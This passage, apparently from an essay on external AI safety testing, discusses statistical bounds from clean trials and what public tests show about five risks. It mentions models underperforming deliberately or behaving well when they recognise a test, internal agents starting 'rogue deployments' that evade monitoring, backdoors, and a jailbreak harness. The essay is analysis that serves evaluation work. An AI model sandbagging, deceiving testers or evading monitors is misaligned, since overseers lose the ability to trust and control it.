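It also helps to test easier tasks, such as the individual steps of an attack. A model that fails every step is probably a long way from completing the attack, while one that fails only the last step may just need a better prompt. The tester should count refusals and keep raising the budget until the score stops rising.

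Kimi K3's results on ExploitBench in July 2026 meet most of these conditions. K3 never built a complete exploit and missed most of the partial credit, although its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. The leading American models succeeded on about half of the flaws, so the test could detect the skill. This is fairly good evidence that K3 couldn't build complete exploits of this kind at the time, though someone who fine-tuned the model might do better. By contrast, Fable 5 made no progress on offensive tasks because its classifiers stopped it, so the result is not evidence of what the underlying model could or couldn't do.

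Testers can also compare a model with one whose risks are well understood. The Frontier Model Forum considers a new model acceptable if it is broadly weaker than a model that experts have judged safe without safeguards. Outsiders can make this comparison with public benchmarks, but it works less well if the new model has a skill that the old benchmarks don't cover, such as operating a computer.

Deliberate underperformance is the hardest explanation of a poor test result for outsiders to rule out. After an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning, METR concluded that the model was unlikely to be doing this (*Progress Report June-August 2025*, 2025). OpenAI's answers to a checklist also made METR more confident in its results. Ordinary customers see neither the model's full reasoning nor OpenAI's answers. A model may also behave well partly because it recognises a test.

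### What 300 clean trials prove

For harmful behaviour, the question is usually how often a model does something rather than whether it can. Suppose a tester gives an agent 300 jobs and it never does anything harmful. If p is the true rate of harmful behaviour and the trials are independent, the chance of a clean run is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

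(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.01

If 300 trials of a model produce no harmful cases, the true rate could be zero or as high as about 1%. At 1%, a million uses would produce about 10,000 harmful cases. For any reasonably large number of trials n without a harmful case, the upper bound is roughly 3/n at 95% confidence.

The trial counts in this table come from Kaur.

| Upper bound on the rate | Clean trials needed | Cases still possible in a million uses |
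|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 100 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 10 |

If each trial cost as much as an average task in the Artificial Analysis index, the trials in the last row would cost between about $290,000 and $3.9 million, depending on which of the ten best models the tester chose. A government could afford that for a few behaviours, but most academics couldn't. If any trial produced a harmful result, the tester would need even more trials to establish the same bound.

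The trials are rarely fully independent. If the 300 jobs are 30 scenarios, each worded ten ways, and results within a scenario have a correlation of 0.1, a standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + 9 × 0.1, or 1.9. The tester then has about 158 effective trials and an upper bound of 1.9%, or 19,000 cases in a million. Kaur also warns that an expert who sends a model 100 prompts, adjusting each one in response to the last answer, has run one trial, not 100.

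The trials must also resemble real use. Suppose all 300 test jobs left a password where the agent could steal it, but only one in 1,000 real jobs does. A 1% upper bound on theft in the test would then imply at most about ten thefts per million real jobs. But if the test jobs were less tempting than real ones, the clean run would give no reliable bound.

A test that finds no harmful answers is most useful as evidence about common problems. On a benchmark of 520 prompts, a model that answers harmfully 0.5% of the time is about 14 times as likely to get this result as one that does so 1% of the time, so the result strongly favours the lower rate. But a model with a rate of 0.005% is only 1.03 times as likely to get it as one with a rate of 0.01%, so the result is almost no evidence either way. Readers often can't do these calculations for company tests. Kaur reviewed nine public documents about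 frontier models and found only one result that gave the exact number of both harmful cases and total cases.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, describe a method that reduces the need for huge tests. They estimate each query's probability of producing the bad behaviour, and find that the highest of these probabilities rise predictably as the number of queries grows. This let them forecast what would happen with up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. Testers with access to log-probabilities have an advantage in using this method.

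### Five risks

Misuse by customers is the risk that outsiders can test most directly, because they face the same safeguards as an attacker. If several people can reproduce a jailbreak, it works on the current product. Failing to find one proves less, because a determined attacker may try harder. When the UK AI Security Institute's experts broke GPT-5.5's safeguards, they used OpenAI's Codex to build a harness that inserted the same bypass at every turn. OpenAI advises testers to match the resources of the attacker they have in mind, since an unrealistically large budget can exaggerate the danger. Outsiders can't measure what a closed model would do without its classifiers or how often customers misuse it.

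Someone who steals a model's weights gets the model without the filters and can fine-tune it. *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* therefore argues that evaluators need similarly deep access to judge this threat. Tests of the public product show only the minimum a thief would gain, and not how well the company guards its computers. Public tests of open models can, however, show when an open model matches a closed one, at which point stealing the closed one is worth much less. In hacking, open models have recently taken about four to seven months to catch up.

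Customers are often well placed to test whether the agents they use will take harmful actions. A company that plans to give an agent 2,000 jobs a year can first try 300 similar jobs on a copy of its own systems. Even if the agent does nothing harmful in those trials, there could still be up to about 20 harmful cases a year, which might be acceptable for sorting invoices but not for making payments. The result applies only to the version and permissions that the company tested. Rare failures will mostly happen to other customers, so the developer's records are the best source of evidence about them. Reasoning traces can also show that an agent considered a harmful action and decided against it.

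The agents that companies use internally are much harder for outsiders to judge. In its assessment of four companies in February and March 2026, METR considered what harmful actions an agent could take (means), whether it might attempt them (motive), and whether the company's security and monitoring would let it succeed (opportunity). METR concluded that internal agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't make it highly robust. It expected the robustness of such deployments to increase substantially within months. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) adds that it would be very hard for current models to disable or fool the monitors.

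Tests of released models contributed to METR's assessment, mostly as evidence about means and motive. They can't show what permissions an internal agent has or how closely anyone monitors it. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists further questions that the public needs evidence on, including whether a company's training hides signs of worse misbehaviour and how much AI speeds up its research. Answering these questions requires the company's own records.

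Secrecy matters least for judging the risk of broad social effects, such as changes in jobs or political opinion. Testing a model alone reveals little about these effects, but outsiders can study the people who use it. Neither the persuasion experiments nor the research on programmers' output needed access to a model's weights. Company records would still help researchers learn who uses a model and for what, which would help them judge whether the people they studied are typical.

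| Risk | What public testing settles | What it suggests | What needs privileged access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse by customers | Whether a particular jailbreak works on the current product | How much skill an attacker needs, and at least some of what the model can do | Abilities without safeguards, misuse in real traffic |
| Theft of weights | Whether an open model performs as well on the same tests | The least that a thief would gain | Security of the weights, abilities that fine-tuning brings out |
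| Harmful action by customers' agents | That a particular failure can happen, and a bound on its rate in similar jobs | How often other customers might see it | Reasoning traces, incidents across all customers |
| Harm from internal use | Almost nothing | What internal agents can probably do, at a minimum | Internal models, permissions, monitoring, incident logs |
| Broad social effects | Effects on the people and settings studied (with user studies) | Effects of newer models and in other settings | Detailed usage records |

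### Is public testing enough?

The best argument for relying on public tests is that many people can run them for months under the conditions that customers face. Testers with privileged access often have little time. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that some now get days instead of weeks before a release, and often share a single connection to the model with strict usage limits. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio had eight days with early versions of GPT-5.5, according to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*.

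A large and varied group can also notice more than a single expert team can. In Mahran's theory, a group of evaluators can detect more than any one member because each may notice differences that the others miss, though the group still misses any difference that no member can notice. Outsiders also don't need a company's permission to publish, and they have much less to lose if they upset one. In METR's assessment of internal agents, a company could drop out without anyone being told, up until it approved the use of its private information. METR says that its need for good relationships with the companies affected some of its decisions, including how hard it pushed back on redactions.

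That freedom is still easier to use with some models than others. METR lists 15 reports on the abilities of particular models, and only three had no company involvement. All three were about DeepSeek and Alibaba Qwen models, whose developers publish the weights.

The strongest objection to relying on public tests is that they come too late. Attackers can use a model on the day of its release, and AI agents used inside the company can do harm before then. Charnock and colleagues argue that when outsiders cannot test a model before release, the company may miss a dangerous capability and make a worse release decision. The delay is more serious when the company publishes the model's weights, because it cannot recall them.

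More testers will reduce random error, but if the same classifier blocks all of them, a thousand people may learn little more about the capability it hides than one person would. Testers can also miss backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model behave differently. Charnock and colleagues note that methods based only on a model's outputs have proved unreliable for finding them. For theft and internal use, the most important evidence is outside the product.

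Both arguments are right about different decisions, and which one applies depends mostly on how bad a mistake would be. Under Kaur's rule, if releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and an official initially thinks safe and unsafe are equally likely, the evidence must favour safety by 100 to 1. A tester would need 915 trials with no harmful result to get that much evidence that a harm rate is 0.5% rather than 1%, and 92,097 to get it for 0.005% rather than 0.01%. A buyer who can switch back to the old model next week can accept far weaker evidence.

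The two sides should therefore agree that public evidence is enough to choose a model for ordinary work, especially after a trial on the buyer's own tasks, and that a valid public demonstration of harm is enough reason to act. If an outsider shows that a jailbreak produces dangerous instructions, the developer should tighten the safeguards without waiting for a tester with privileged access to confirm it. Officials can also give low priority to a model that is consistently weaker than others already in wide use, as long as it has no new kind of skill and its failures to answer reflect real inability.

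Good results from public testing aren't enough reason to trust a company's security or to give its internal agents more freedom. Tests that start after release also can't justify publishing the weights of a model with new and dangerous abilities, because the company needs test results before it publishes them, including results from fine-tuned versions.

The hardest case is a new closed model that is stronger than anything on the market, has filters that seem to work, and has had only a week of outside testing. Supporters of release can argue that wide use will reveal problems sooner and that the company can still withdraw the model. Opponents can argue that the first serious failure might do damage that withdrawal can't undo. Public tests of earlier models can inform the decision to release or delay but can't settle it, because evidence about the new model is still missing and the disagreement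 is partly about which risks to accept.
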